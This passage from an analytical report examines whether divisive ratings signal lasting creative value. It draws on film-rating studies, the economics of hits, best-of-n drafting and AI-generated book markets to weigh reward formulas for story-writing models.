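| 9 | 2.8 |
| 9.5 | 2.1 |

Ranking works by raw SD therefore tends to favor those with middling averages, whether or not they have any fans. The usual correction is to divide the SD by its largest possible value. *Coefficients of Variation in Variables with Bounded Scales* (2017) suggests the same divisor. The result, which Mestdagh calls the relative standard deviation, runs from 0 for full agreement to 1 when all the ratings are at the two ends of the scale. Of the three stories at the start, which all averaged 5.5, the steady one scores 0.11, the scattered one 0.64 and the polarizing one 0.87.

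The correction can go too far when averages differ. Sun contrasts *Breaking Dawn* with *The Fellowship of the Ring*, which 79% of Amazon reviewers gave five stars and 5% gave one:

| Book | Mean | SD | Largest possible SD | Relative SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breaking Dawn* | 3.6 | 1.62 | 1.91 | 0.85 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 4.5 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 0.83 |

The two books are almost equally divisive by this measure, although one has four times the share of one-star ratings. The relative SD measures how close a book's ratings come to the most divided ratings possible for its mean, and ratings with a mean of 4.5 can't be very divided. A story that 95% of readers rated 10 and 5% rated 1 would have the maximum relative SD of 1.

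Comparing works with nearly the same mean avoids both problems, because the limit is then the same for all of them. With enough works, a developer could instead estimate the typical SD at each mean and see which works exceed it.

Real ratings don't always vary most where the limit allows the most variance. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) collected about 255,000 photographs from an online contest site, with an average of 210 votes each on a scale from 1 to 10. Photos with averages near the middle tended to have *less* variance than those nearer either end. Most photos' ratings were spread much less than the limit allows, so it had little effect on them. Dividing by the limit would make the highest- and lowest-rated photos look even more divisive.

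### Unconventional or good?

Murray and colleagues also found that, among photos with similar averages, those with high variance were more likely to be edgy or open to interpretation, while those with low variance tended to have conventional subjects and styles. One photo, entered in a contest called "Faceless", averaged 5.5 with an SD of 2.3. Judging by the comments, many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude.

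This was an informal inspection, not a blind test in which judges labelled photos without seeing the votes. The result fits the idea that a wide spread signals distinctiveness, but Murray and colleagues found unconventional photos among both the good and the poor ones. Photos with high variance and a low mean were usually both poor and unusual.

Few of the photos seem to have split voters into opposing camps. A single bell curve described most sets of votes well, and allowing up to three peaks improved the fit only slightly. Some of the spread may also have come from the contest rules. Contests with no set subject had some of the lowest variance, and Murray and colleagues suggest that in the others, voters disagreed about how well a photo fitted the brief. Raters who judge stories written to a prompt could disagree for the same reason.

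Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot studied novelty more directly in 2024. According to Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas*, their five experiments covered business pitches from the television show *Shark Tank*, films from the Sundance festival, abstract art and unusual sandwiches. The University of Utah reports that the more unconventional a film or company was, the more widely opinions about it varied. Johnson says people tend to see mixed reviews as a bad sign, when they should expect them for any new idea.

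Even if most original works get widely spread ratings, they may be a minority of the works that do. Suppose 10% of stories are original, and that 60% of those and 20% of the rest have widely spread ratings. Out of 1,000 stories, 60 original ones and 180 others would have a wide spread. Selecting for spread would raise the share of original stories from 10% to 25%, which is useful for deciding what to read next. But three out of four selected stories would still be unoriginal, and some of the original ones could be bad.

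Sun's model has a stronger implication, that the best-matched readers get more from a divisive work than from a safe one with the same average rating. A developer could test this with stories that have the same mean rating. After a first group of readers rated the stories, the developer would use other stories to find new readers who share the tastes of each story's fans, then ask them to rate that story. If the model is right, the new readers matched to divisive stories should give higher ratings than those matched to safe ones. If the first group's high ratings were mostly noise or generosity, much of the divisive stories' advantage should disappear.

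## Do polarizing works become cult works or win later reappraisal?

Some works that divided their first audience later gained a devoted following or came to be seen as classics. If this usually happened, a wide spread of early ratings would be evidence of lasting value. Famous examples can't show whether it usually happens, because hardly anyone remembers the divisive works that never won later admirers.

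### Cult status and reappraisal

A cult work has a fairly small audience that is unusually devoted to it. Reappraisal is a lasting rise in a work's reputation compared with its first reception. A film can have a cult audience without being reappraised, or be reappraised without having a cult audience. For example, people may return every year to a film they still consider terrible.

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
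|---|---|---|
| Repeat viewings per viewer | Cult status | Few services publish the figures |
| Fan activity, such as midnight screenings and fan fiction | Cult status | It misses people who love a work privately |
| Rank in polls held decades apart | Reappraisal | The voters change as well as their opinions |
| References in later works | Lasting influence | One famous scene can attract most of them |
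| A place on a preservation list | Lasting importance | It is a yes-or-no measure, and some choices reflect historical interest |

The best-studied preservation list is the National Film Registry. The US Library of Congress adds 25 films to it each year for their "cultural, historic, or aesthetic importance", and each film must be at least ten years old. The list reached 900 titles in December 2024, according to Criterion's *2024 Additions to the National Film Registry* (2024).

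### How rare are polarizing films?

*The evolving perception of controversial movies* (Amendola, Marra and Quartin, 2015) is the largest study of divided film audiences. It uses ratings collected in January 2015 from IMDb, a film database whose users score films from 1 to 10. The sample has almost 440 million ratings of 19,017 films from 1915 to 2014, each rated at least 1,000 times.

They defined two indexes. If p(i) is the share of ratings equal to i, and m is the mean rating, then

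H = √( Σ p(i) × (i − m)² ) / 4.5

S = 1 − √( Σ (p(i) − 0.1)² ) / √0.9

H measures "hard" controversy. It works like the relative SD from the previous section, except that it divides by 4.5 whatever the film's mean. S measures "soft" controversy and reaches 1 when all ten scores are equally common. For the three stories from the start, H equals the relative SD because they all average 5.5, but S puts the scattered story first:

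| Story | H | S |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Polarizing | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Scattered | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Amendola and colleagues counted a film as polarized if its H was above 0.64, the value for perfectly scattered ratings. Few films passed:

| Number of ratings | Films | Average H | Polarized films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 49,999 | 16,924 | 0.45 | 606 (3.6%) |
| 50,000 or more | 2,093 | 0.40 | 5 (0.24%) |

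The threshold is only a rough test for two camps. If half the viewers gave a film a 3 and half gave it an 8, H would be 0.56 and the film wouldn't pass. If 40% gave it a 1 and the rest spread their ratings evenly from 2 to 10, H would be 0.70 and it would pass, although it has no cluster of fans. A film that averages 9 can't pass with any distribution of ratings.

Polarized films are very rare among the films with the most ratings, perhaps because they don't attract large audiences, or because they stop being polarized when they do. Amendola and colleagues found no sign that controversy makes films popular.

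### Does controversy fade?

Among films with middling average ratings (between 4 and 7), newer ones divide people more. H rose by 0.0013 per year of release, or 0.065 over fifty years. Either the industry has started to make more divisive films, or films divide people less as they age.

To choose between these explanations, Amendola and colleagues used an earlier snapshot from January 2013, which covered 6,030 films with more than 5,000 ratings each. They compared each film's H in 2013 and 2015, then fitted the equation

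dH/dt = −(H − 0.21) / 45

where t is in years. Each year, in other words, a film's H closes about 1/45 of its remaining distance to 0.21, a very low value. Solving the equation gives

H after t years = 0.21 + (H at the start − 0.21) × exp(−t/45)

A film that starts with a controversy score of 0.70 falls to 0.68 after two years and to a projected 0.39 after 45 years, slightly below the average for popular films. For soft controversy, the equivalent projection is 42 years. The researchers therefore extrapolated from two years of very small changes when they concluded that controversial films become mainstream in 40 to 50 years.

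The snapshots cover the same films, so the change between them can't come from comparing old films with different new ones. But two dates can't show the shape of a curve, as Amendola and colleagues acknowledge. They also can't separate the aging of films from changes in IMDb's users between 2013 and 2015, or show that anyone changed their mind. Each snapshot includes all ratings up to that date, so H can fall because new viewers have milder opinions, even if the original fans and detractors feel as strongly as ever.

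The study's own figures are another reason for doubt. In the sample of middling films, a typical film from 2000 had an H of 0.48. Under the equation, that would fall to 0.30 after another fifty years, but films from 1950 had an H of about 0.42. The two calculations use somewhat different sets of films, but the gap is large enough to suggest that controversy fades more slowly than the snapshots imply, or that older films were originally more divisive.

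A film can become less controversial without becoming better liked. Mean ratings also drifted, toward 4.7, at a rate that would close 63% of the gap in 120 years. On these estimates, a film that starts with an H of 0.70 and a mean of 5.5 would have an H of 0.39 and a mean of about 5.2 after 45 years, so viewers would have come to agree that it was mediocre. Individual films can do much better, but the typical polarizing film in the data was not becoming a classic. Older films do have higher average ratings on IMDb, by about 0.7 points per fifty years, which Amendola and colleagues explain by suggesting that people still watch and rate old films only if they are good.

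### Loved as good or loved as bad?

Stat Significant's *Which Movies Are the Most Polarizing?* ranks films by the standard deviation of their ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. *Plan 9 from Outer Space* (1959) comes first. *The Rocky Horror Picture Show* and *Pink Flamingos*, which both found devoted audiences at midnight screenings, are also near the top, but so are *Twilight*, *Transformers* and *The Passion of the Christ*.

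*Plan 9* is a science-fiction film about aliens who raise the dead, with wooden acting and a cardboard gravestone that falls over on screen. Harry and Michael Medved left it out of their 1978 book on the fifty worst films, and readers wrote in to complain. The Medveds named it the worst film ever made in their next book, and it then became a regular at midnight screenings. Its fans and detractors may largely agree that Ed Wood directed it badly and disagree only about whether that is fun to watch. Fans of *Rocky Horror*, a musical parody of old horror films, and *Pink Flamingos*, a deliberately disgusting comedy, come closer to loving them as good films, because they enjoy what the filmmakers intended. Both films are now in the National Film Registry, as is *The Texas Chain Saw Massacre*, another film near the top of the ranking. Celluloid Junkie's *25 Films Named to National Film Registry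 for Preservation* (2024) lists *The Texas Chain Saw Massacre* among that year's additions.

MovieLens has collected ratings only since 1995, decades after these films came out. By then *Plan 9* had a reputation as the worst film ever made, and many viewers probably watched it for that reason. The wide spread of its ratings may result from its cult status rather than being an early sign of it.

The distinction between good and bad matters even more in *What is the Most Divisive Film?*, a blog post that ranks films by the variance of their ratings on Letterboxd, a social network for film fans. It covers popular films with more than 7,000 ratings. The author converted Letterboxd's half-star scale to scores from 0 to 9, so H can be calculated as it was for IMDb:

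| Film | Variance | H | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Love on a Leash* (2011) | 16.2 | 0.90 | So bad it's good |
| *The Room* (2003) | 13.2 | 0.81 | So bad it's good |
| *Troll 2* (1990) | 10.2 | 0.71 | So bad it's good |
| *Wavelength* (1967) | 7.4 | 0.60 | Experimental film in which little happens |
| *Triumph of the Will* (1935) | 7.3 | 0.60 | Nazi propaganda film that won critical acclaim |
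| *Salò* (1975) | 6.8 | 0.58 | Gruesome film, banned in the UK for 25 years |

Only three films from before 2000 are above the 0.64 threshold, and people enjoy all three for being bad. *Wavelength*, the kind of experimental work that defenders of divisive art usually have in mind, falls just short. Ranking by spread alone therefore mostly finds bad films that people enjoy laughing at. Asking viewers to rate enjoyment and quality separately would help distinguish these films from ones that people love because they admire them.

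### Survivorship bias

People who argue that great works divide opinion tend to start with cult films and look back at how audiences first received them. This leaves out the divisive films that nobody remembers, an error called survivorship bias.

Suppose 10,000 films come out and 3.6% of them are polarizing, the share that Amendola and colleagues found among less popular films. Suppose also that 100 films become cult films and that 60 of those were polarizing:

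| | Became a cult film | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizing | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| Not polarizing | 40 | 9,600 | 9,640 |

Only 17% of polarizing films became cult films, but they were still 40 times as likely as other films to do so. Among cult films, 60% were polarizing.

Studies that use film databases can also miss failures. If 60 polarizing films succeeded and 300 failed, but 200 of the failures were too obscure to reach 1,000 ratings, a study with that minimum would include 60 successes and 100 failures. The success rate would appear to be 38% instead of 17%.

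Nobody has measured the real values for this table. Even the 3.6% is based on ratings given by 2015, not on opinions when the films came out.

### Can anyone predict lasting significance?

Testing whether early disagreement predicts later standing would require starting with early ratings and following every film, including the forgotten ones. *Cross-evaluation of metrics to estimate the significance of creative works* (Wasserman, Zeng and Amaral, 2015) is one of the largest tests of which measures are associated with lasting significance, but it didn't start with early data.

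They used a section of IMDb where users list references from one film to another. *Raising Arizona* (1987), for example, refers to *The Evil Dead* (1981) because the main characters drive the same model of car. The network covered 15,425 American films and 42,794 references. They then tested how well various measures identified the films in the National Film Registry. Each score in the table is the chance that a statistical model based on that measure ranks a random registry film above a random non-registry film, so guessing would score 0.50.

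| Measure | Score | Films with data |
|---|---|---|
| Metacritic (average of critics' reviews) | 0.93 | 13% |
| IMDb average rating | 0.88 | 96% |
| References 25 or more years later | 0.88 | 100% |
| Roger Ebert's star rating | 0.87 | 24% |
| All references | 0.86 | 100% |
| Number of IMDb ratings | 0.76 | 96% |

Wasserman and colleagues favored late references, meaning those from films made at least 25 years later. On their own, late references scored no higher than IMDb's average rating, but they added more to a combined model. Removing them worsened the model's fit about twice as much as removing the Metacritic score.

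When the researchers gave registry films and other films equal weight, late references predicted whether a film was in the registry with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing "no" every time. Lincoln Daily News described late references as a nearly infallible predictor, with an accuracy above 91%. But only 5.4% of the films old enough to have late references were in the registry, so guessing "no" for every film would be right about 95% of the time.

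The measure takes 25 years to collect, so it can't identify which new films will become classics. It also isn't a pure forecast of the registry's choices. The Library of Congress began choosing films in the late 1980s and the study counted references up to 2011, so some references came after the film was already on the list. Many of a film's references can also be to a single scene. For *The Seven Year Itch*, 55% of the references with a description concerned the scene in which Marilyn Monroe's white dress blows up.

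Most films with lasting influence don't seem to have been hated at first. Northwestern University's *Data analysis trumps critics, wisdom of crowds and number of awards* lists the registry films referenced most often long after their release as *The Wizard of Oz*, *Star Wars*, *Psycho*, *Casablanca* and *Gone With the Wind*, all widely enjoyed. Shin and Park (2019), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cultural Memes and Application to Massive Movie Data*, looked for films whose themes became more common over the next few years. These films averaged 6.92 on IMDb, compared with 6.56 for other films, and critics' ratings differed more, averaging 7.07 compared with 5.96. Some of these films may have joined a trend early rather than started it.

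High ratings don't reliably predict a film's influence. Spitz and Horvát (2014), in *Measuring Long-Term Impact Based on Network Centrality*, ranked more than 40,000 films by their influence on later ones. The IMDb averages of the top 50 ranged from 6.0 to 9.2, and most of the leading films won no awards within two years of release. But all but one had above-average ratings, which suggests that influential films tend to be generally liked rather than polarizing.

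None of these three studies tested the spread of ratings, but researchers could now do so for films from the late 1990s because MovieLens records the date of each rating. They would measure the spread of each film's ratings in its first year, match divisive films with others that had the same early mean and number of ratings, and count references to both groups 25 years later.

### Polls that count only favorites

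Whether a divisive work appears to have won reappraisal can depend on which poll is used. Every ten years, the British magazine *Sight and Sound* asks critics, academics, programmers and others for their ten favorite films, according to The Independent's *Sight and Sound's Greatest Films of All Time poll* (2022). Voters have no way to vote against a film.

Suppose 13 out of 100 voters give a film a 10 and list it among their favorites, while the other 87 give it a 4. A second film gets an 8 from everyone but is nobody's favorite. The first film wins a poll of favorites by 13 votes to none, although its mean rating is only 4.8.

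The 2022 winner had about that level of support. Sight and Sound reports that 1,639 voters named nearly 4,000 films. The winner was *Jeanne Dielman, 23 quai du Commerce, 1080 Bruxelles* (1975), Chantal Akerman's slow film of more than three hours about a widow's daily routine. Canon Fodder's *Being a post-mortem on Sight & Sound's disastrous 2022 survey*, a blog post hostile to the poll's politics, counted 215 votes for it, or 13% of the ballots. Many of the other 87% of voters may have admired the film but liked ten others more, and some may not have seen it.

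*Jeanne Dielman*'s rise from 36th in 2012 may reflect a change in the electorate as well as reappraisal, since the number of voters had nearly doubled from 846. When Canon Fodder recounted the 2022 ballots using only the people it considered professional critics, *Vertigo* narrowly came first and *Jeanne Dielman* second. That would still be a large rise, and some of it probably reflects easier access, since the film had been hard to see until a disc release three years before the 2012 poll.

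### A neglected film and a divisive novel

*Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory* disappointed at the box office in 1971. Wasserman and colleagues found no references to it in films made in the next four years. It gained a following about a decade later through home video and repeated television broadcasts, and by 2011 it had 52 late references, the 37th-highest total in their data. They noted that it wasn't yet in the National Film Registry but might be one day. The Library of Congress added it in December 2014, weeks before their paper appeared.

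But a poor box office doesn't mean that audiences were divided. Roger Ebert gave the film four stars when it came out. It seems to have struggled more because few people saw it than because few people liked it, so even a perfect measure of early disagreement might have missed it.

Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851) is a better example of a divided reception. In London, the magazine *John Bull* called it Melville's most extraordinary book, while the *Athenaeum* dismissed it as an "ill-compounded mixture of romance and matter-of-fact". Some of the hostility had little to do with taste. The British edition left out the epilogue, in which the narrator survives the shipwreck, so reviewers complained that a dead man couldn't have told the story.

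*Moby-Dick* sold only a little over 3,000 copies in the United States during Melville's lifetime and was out of print when he died in 1891. Its reputation recovered around 1920, helped by Raymond Weaver's biography of him in 1921 and an admiring essay by D. H. Lawrence in 1923. The original reviewers didn't change their minds. Weaver and Lawrence were both born more than thirty years after the book came out, so no survey of readers in 1851 could have included the people who made it a classic.

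## What does the economics of hits imply for a creative model's objective?

*Moby-Dick* was a commercial failure in Melville's lifetime, and its publishers couldn't have known it would become a classic. Publishers, film studios and record labels survive such failures because a few successes pay for the rest. If valuable creative work usually comes from rare successes, that is an argument for training a model to aim for them, even if its typical story gets worse.

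### How a few hits pay for the flops

Suppose a publisher spends $50,000 on each of ten books. Nine bring in $20,000 each and one brings in $600,000. The nine lose money, but the publisher makes a profit of $280,000 overall. A book can't lose more than the $50,000 it cost, however much readers hate it, but a hit's earnings have no such limit.

The proportions are fairly realistic. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) cites industry estimates that about 10% of new films succeed commercially, with similar figures for books and music.

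De Vany and Walls (1999), in *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, studied the box-office revenue of 2,015 films released from 1984 to 1996. They found that the highest revenues follow a Pareto distribution:

P(revenue > x) = (x / k)^(−α)

Here k is the revenue at which the pattern starts, and a lower α means more extreme hits. If α were 1.5, doubling the revenue threshold would leave about a third as many films above it. If the formula applied to every film, the top 1% would earn 22% of total revenue.

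When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite. In practice, the variance of a sample tends to keep growing as the sample gets larger, because sooner or later it includes an even bigger hit. De Vany and Walls conclude that revenue forecasts have "zero precision", meaning that a studio can estimate the average but can't put limits on how far a film's revenue might be from it.

Infinite variance is a property of the fitted curve, and other curves also fit the data. Sinha and Pan's *How a "Hit" is Born* found that a log-normal distribution, which has finite variance, described the US earnings of films released from 2000 to 2004. Only the top films approximately followed a power law, with α near the borderline value of 2. Both curves are still heavily skewed. The skew isn't only due to expensive films earning more, since Walls's *General stable models of the rate of return to Hollywood films*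 found a similar pattern in the return on investment.

Cinemas can also change how many screens show a film once audiences have seen it, so they didn't have to predict that *Home Alone* would be a hit. It had no stars and opened on just over 1,000 screens, but it was on more than 2,000 by its eighth week. *Waterworld* cost $175 million and opened on over 2,000 screens, but it was down to 500 by its tenth. *Home Alone* earned nearly four times as much.

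### Why hits are hard to predict

Hits are hard to predict partly because people copy one another. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts had 14,341 people download unfamiliar songs. Only some could see what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

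In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers showed 12,207 participants inverted popularity figures for songs. The false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

Sales figures and upvotes partly reflect early luck. Reward models such as *LitBench*'s learn from upvotes, but the text of a story contains no information about that luck. This limits how well any reward model can predict hits from text alone.

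Unpredictability also makes extra attempts more valuable. Imagine nine songs whose appeal runs from 1 to 9, and a label that can afford to release three. If the label can predict appeal perfectly, it releases the 9, the 8 and the 7, and releasing the other six later adds nothing better than a 6. If it chooses at random, the best of its three songs will have an appeal of 7.5 on average, so releasing all nine raises the expected appeal of the best song from 7.5 to 9.

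Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated the size of this effect for recorded music, where the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. Using sales of digital tracks in 17 countries, they modelled consumer surplus, the value listeners gained beyond what they paid. In their model, tripling the number of songs added nearly 20 times as much consumer surplus when labels predicted success imperfectly as when they predicted it perfectly. The ratio depends on how well labels can predict success, which is hard to measure.

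### The best of n attempts

The same reasoning applies to a model that writes several drafts. If the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve and each draft is independent of the others, then

expected quality of the best draft = mean + m(n) × SD

where m(n) depends only on the number of drafts. The SD here measures how much quality varies across a model's works, not how much readers disagree about one of them. Compare a safe model, with a mean of 6 and an SD of 0.5, with a risky one that has a mean of 5 and an SD of 1.5:

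| Drafts | m(n) | Best from the safe model | Best from the risky model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.28 | 5.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6.42 | 6.27 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.51 | 6.54 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.77 | 7.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.25 | 8.76 |

The risky model starts one point behind and gains one more point than the safe model for each unit of m(n), so it scores higher once m(n) exceeds 1, which happens at four drafts.

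The benefit of more attempts grows much faster when results are as skewed as film revenues. Going from 10 to 100 drafts raises the risky model's best result from 7.3 to 8.8. If results instead follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5, the same increase makes the expected best result about 4.6 times as large.

*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) applies this logic to groups that come up with ideas. In its theory, the quality of a group's best ideas depends on the average quality of its ideas, how many it has, how much they vary in quality, and how well the group recognizes the good ones. The paper found that groups whose members worked alone before meeting produced more and better ideas, and judged them more accurately, than groups that worked together throughout.

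The table assumes somebody always recognizes the best draft. If the judge's scores correlate with true quality at ρ, the expected gain shrinks to ρ × m(n) × SD. Suppose the judge makes equally large errors on both models' drafts. With a correlation of 0.5 on the risky model's drafts, that model needs 10 drafts instead of 4 to overtake the safe one. With a correlation of 0.33, the average Jiang and colleagues found between reward models' scores and human ratings, it needs about 55.

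Similar drafts reduce the gain too. If three quarters of the variance in quality comes from something all the drafts share, such as a weak premise, the expected gain from ten drafts falls by half. A model that has collapsed to a few plots therefore gains little from extra attempts.

### When one champion is enough

Venture capital firms face a similar problem, since most of their returns come from a few startups. Andrey Malenko and colleagues found that many US firms let a single enthusiastic partner, or "champion", approve an early-stage investment even if the others are unconvinced. The same firms tend to require a majority or unanimous vote for later-stage investments.

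To see what this rule would do with fiction, take the three stories from the section on pooled scores. Everyone gives the safe story A a 6. The divisive story B gets a 10 from 40% of readers and a 4 from the rest, while the shocking story S gets a 9 from 20% and a 1 from the rest. The table shows how often a panel of five random readers would accept each story:

| Story | Champion rule: at least one reader gives it 9 or more | Majority rule: at least three readers give it 6 or more |
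|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% |
| B | 92% | 32% |
| S | 67% | 6% |

The champion rule nearly always accepts B, but it also accepts S, which has a mean rating of only 2.6, two times out of three. That may be fine if acceptance means that an editor reads the story again, but the rule would be a bad way to choose the one story that goes to every subscriber.

The rule is also sensitive to rating noise. If each reader has a 5% chance of giving a dull story a 9 by mistake, a panel of five will accept it 23% of the time, and a panel of 25 will accept it 72% of the time. Adding readers makes a champion rule easier to satisfy by accident, even though it makes an average more reliable. Asking the champion to reread and rerate the story a week later would remove many of these errors.

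### One reader, one story

A publisher can spread its risk over many books, but someone who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story usually gets one draft. With a single draft, the risky model beats the safe one only 26% of the time. A quarter of the risky model's stories score below 4, compared with about 1 in 30,000 of the safe model's.

A chatbot could offer more drafts, but reading them takes time. Suppose reading each draft subtracts 0.1 points from the reader's enjoyment. The risky model then does best with eight drafts, for a net result of 6.3, while the safe model does best with three, for 6.1. If each draft subtracts 0.2 points, the safe model wins by 5.9 to 5.7. The case for the risky model therefore depends on readers losing little enjoyment by reading failed drafts. An automatic judge would reduce that loss by screening the drafts, but only if it can tell which story the reader would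 like.

Studios also measure success by revenue, but skewed revenues are no evidence that readers' enjoyment is equally skewed. A film that earns a hundred times as much as another has usually reached far more people, not given each viewer a hundred times the pleasure. If a company serves a million people one story each, with no sharing between them, it can't make up for many disappointed readers with one delighted reader the way a studio makes up for flops with a blockbuster.

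If people shared the stories a model wrote for them, the economics would be closer to those of publishing. Millions of others could read an extraordinary story written for one person, at almost no extra cost. That would justify many failed attempts, provided somebody found the story and it appealed to many people.

A divisive story may not have that reach, since polarized films are very rare among the films with the most IMDb ratings. A novel also can't rely on a few fans buying it repeatedly, as a craft beer can. The economics of hits therefore supports variety across a model's works more than it supports works that divide their readers.

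Divisive stories do have one advantage when readers choose for themselves. Suppose a model writes several stories like B, and liking one makes a reader neither more nor less likely to like another. A reader has a 40% chance of rating any one story 10, but an 87% chance of finding at least one they'd rate 10 among four. The advantage disappears if the four stories are versions of the same one, or if a pooled reward model chooses for the reader.

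### Has AI produced more books that people value?

Self-published e-books are a large test of what happens when new works become very easy to produce. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) estimate that monthly releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. Amazon disputed that growth but wouldn't share its own figures, according to a report quoted by FlowingData.

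Reimers and Waldfogel ran previews of 48,193 books through an AI detector. The share with detected AI text was close to zero until 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025. They used the number of ratings to measure how much people used each book. Books with detected AI text averaged 5.9 ratings, and the others averaged 81.9. Much of that gap reflects differences in age and category, but the AI books still had 61% fewer ratings after adjusting for both. Authors who use AI also tend to be less experienced or less successful. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only 35% to 40% of the gap remained.

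The flood of new releases still included some books that people wanted. In categories where releases grew faster, the books ranked below 200th each month did better than books at the same ranks had before, but the top 200 showed no clear improvement.

A simple calculation shows how cheap attempts can help the middle of a market without doing much for the top. Suppose people write 100,000 books whose quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. AI then adds 200,000 books with a mean of −1. The last two columns show how many good books AI adds if the SD of its books is 1 and if it is 1.5:

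| Quality above | Human-written books | AI books, SD 1 | AI books, SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 31,700 | 50,500 |
| 1 | 15,900 | 4,550 | 18,200 |
| 2 | 2,280 | 270 | 4,550 |
| 3 | 135 | 6 | 766 |

If the quality of AI books has a standard deviation of 1, AI would increase the number of above-average books by 63% but the number of outstanding ones by only about 5%. If the standard deviation is 1.5, AI would write most of the outstanding books, even though the average AI book would be just as poor. The real results look more like the first case. But we can't tell from the table whether the shortage of top AI books comes from too little variation or from a low average, and ratings also depend on marketing and an author's reputation.

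Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books increased readers' consumer surplus by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The January 2026 version of their paper suggested a gain of a quarter to a half. That version did not use AI detection, and it compared hypothetical markets made up entirely of books from the earlier period or entirely of books from the AI period. The newer estimates measure what readers would lose if the AI books released in a given year disappeared. They call the gain modest in their latest abstract, which seems fair given that output tripled.

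AI books are getting closer to the top of fiction sales. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon since January 2023 for AI-generated text. Novels with more than 25% detected AI text made up 20% of the titles, but only 12.1% of sales in the first months after release and 10% of the best-selling 5% of titles. But by the second quarter of 2026, their share of current sales had reached about 20%. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000.

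Some of this success may come from sales that other authors lose. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of novels selling each quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, though this is partly because their sample starts almost empty in 2023 and then fills up. Their comparison of each novel's first 90 days on sale, including any preorders, is more convincing. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per novel without AI text fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the genre group that includes fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from others, but genres differ in many other ways.

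Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that established authors were publishing less, so readers may be gaining while the average book earns less. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI raised the quality and variety of images sold on a marketplace but crowded out images made without it. Chakrabarty and colleagues expect similar effects in music, which they didn't study.

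Commercial hits also don't have to be original. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each book consisted of phrases found in a few other books but not on the web. The figure was 41.6% for the best-selling AI novels, 37.2% for best-selling novels without AI text and 19.1% for books that had won or been nominated for literary awards. Among the AI bestsellers, those with more of these phrases tended to earn more. Training a model to maximize sales might therefore make its writing more familiar rather than more distinctive.

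### Who finds the good ones?

A publisher pays editors to read submissions, but with self-published books much of that work falls to customers. One author in the January version of Reimers and Waldfogel's data had 456 titles, with 37 ratings in total. Amazon limits how many books an author can upload per day and requires authors to declare AI-generated text, but it doesn't share that information with shoppers. Some readers try to warn one another. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies how they voice suspicions about authorship in reviews of technical and trade nonfiction.

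Earlier growth in music releases also depended on new ways to sort them. *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* points to internet radio and online reviewers as alternatives to traditional radio. Aguiar and Waldfogel note that new artists and independent labels took a growing share of bestsellers, a sign that listeners were still finding good music among the extra releases.

Star ratings can help readers avoid bad AI books. But even if a model wrote many novels that a minority of readers would love, a store that sorted books by average rating would make them hard to find. Those readers would need recommendations based on what similar readers had loved.

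## How would a reward for spread or for enthusiastic readers be built?

A developer who wants more novels that a minority of readers would love needs a method other than averaging to combine many ratings into one number. The developer also needs a reward model that can predict that number for new text.

### Four formulas

Let r stand for one reader's rating of a text. Four simple candidates are:

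- the variance bonus, mean(r) + λ × SD(r), where λ sets how much each point of spread is worth
- an upper quantile, the lowest rating that at least a share q of readers don't exceed, with q at 0.9, for example
- the top-quarter average, the mean of the highest 25% of ratings
- the threshold share, the proportion of readers who give the text at least c, such as 9 out of 10

The upper quantile and the top-quarter average both depend on a work's most enthusiastic readers, so both count as upper-quantile rewards. The table applies all four formulas to the safe work A (rated 6 by everyone), the divisive work B (rated 10 by 40% of readers and 4 by 60%) and the shocking work S (rated 9 by 20% and 1 by 80%).

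| Score | A | B | S | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.16 | A, B, S |
| Mean | 6.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 | B, A, S |
| SD alone | 0 | 2.94 | 3.20 | S, B, A |
| Mean + 1 × SD | 6.0 | 9.3 | 5.8 | B, A, S |
| Mean + 2 × SD | 6.0 | 12.3 | 9.0 | B, S, A |
| 75th percentile | 6 | 10 | 1 | B, A, S |
| 90th percentile | 6 | 10 | 9 | B, S, A |
| Top-quarter average | 6 | 10 | 7.4 | B, S, A |
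| Share giving 9 or more | 0% | 40% | 20% | B, S, A |

All four formulas can rank B first. It is harder to decide where to rank S, which four in five readers gave the lowest possible rating. Under the variance bonus, S overtakes A when 2.6 + 3.20λ is greater than 6, or λ is above about 1.06, and overtakes B only when λ reaches about 14.6. Rewarding the SD alone is like making λ so large that the mean no longer matters.

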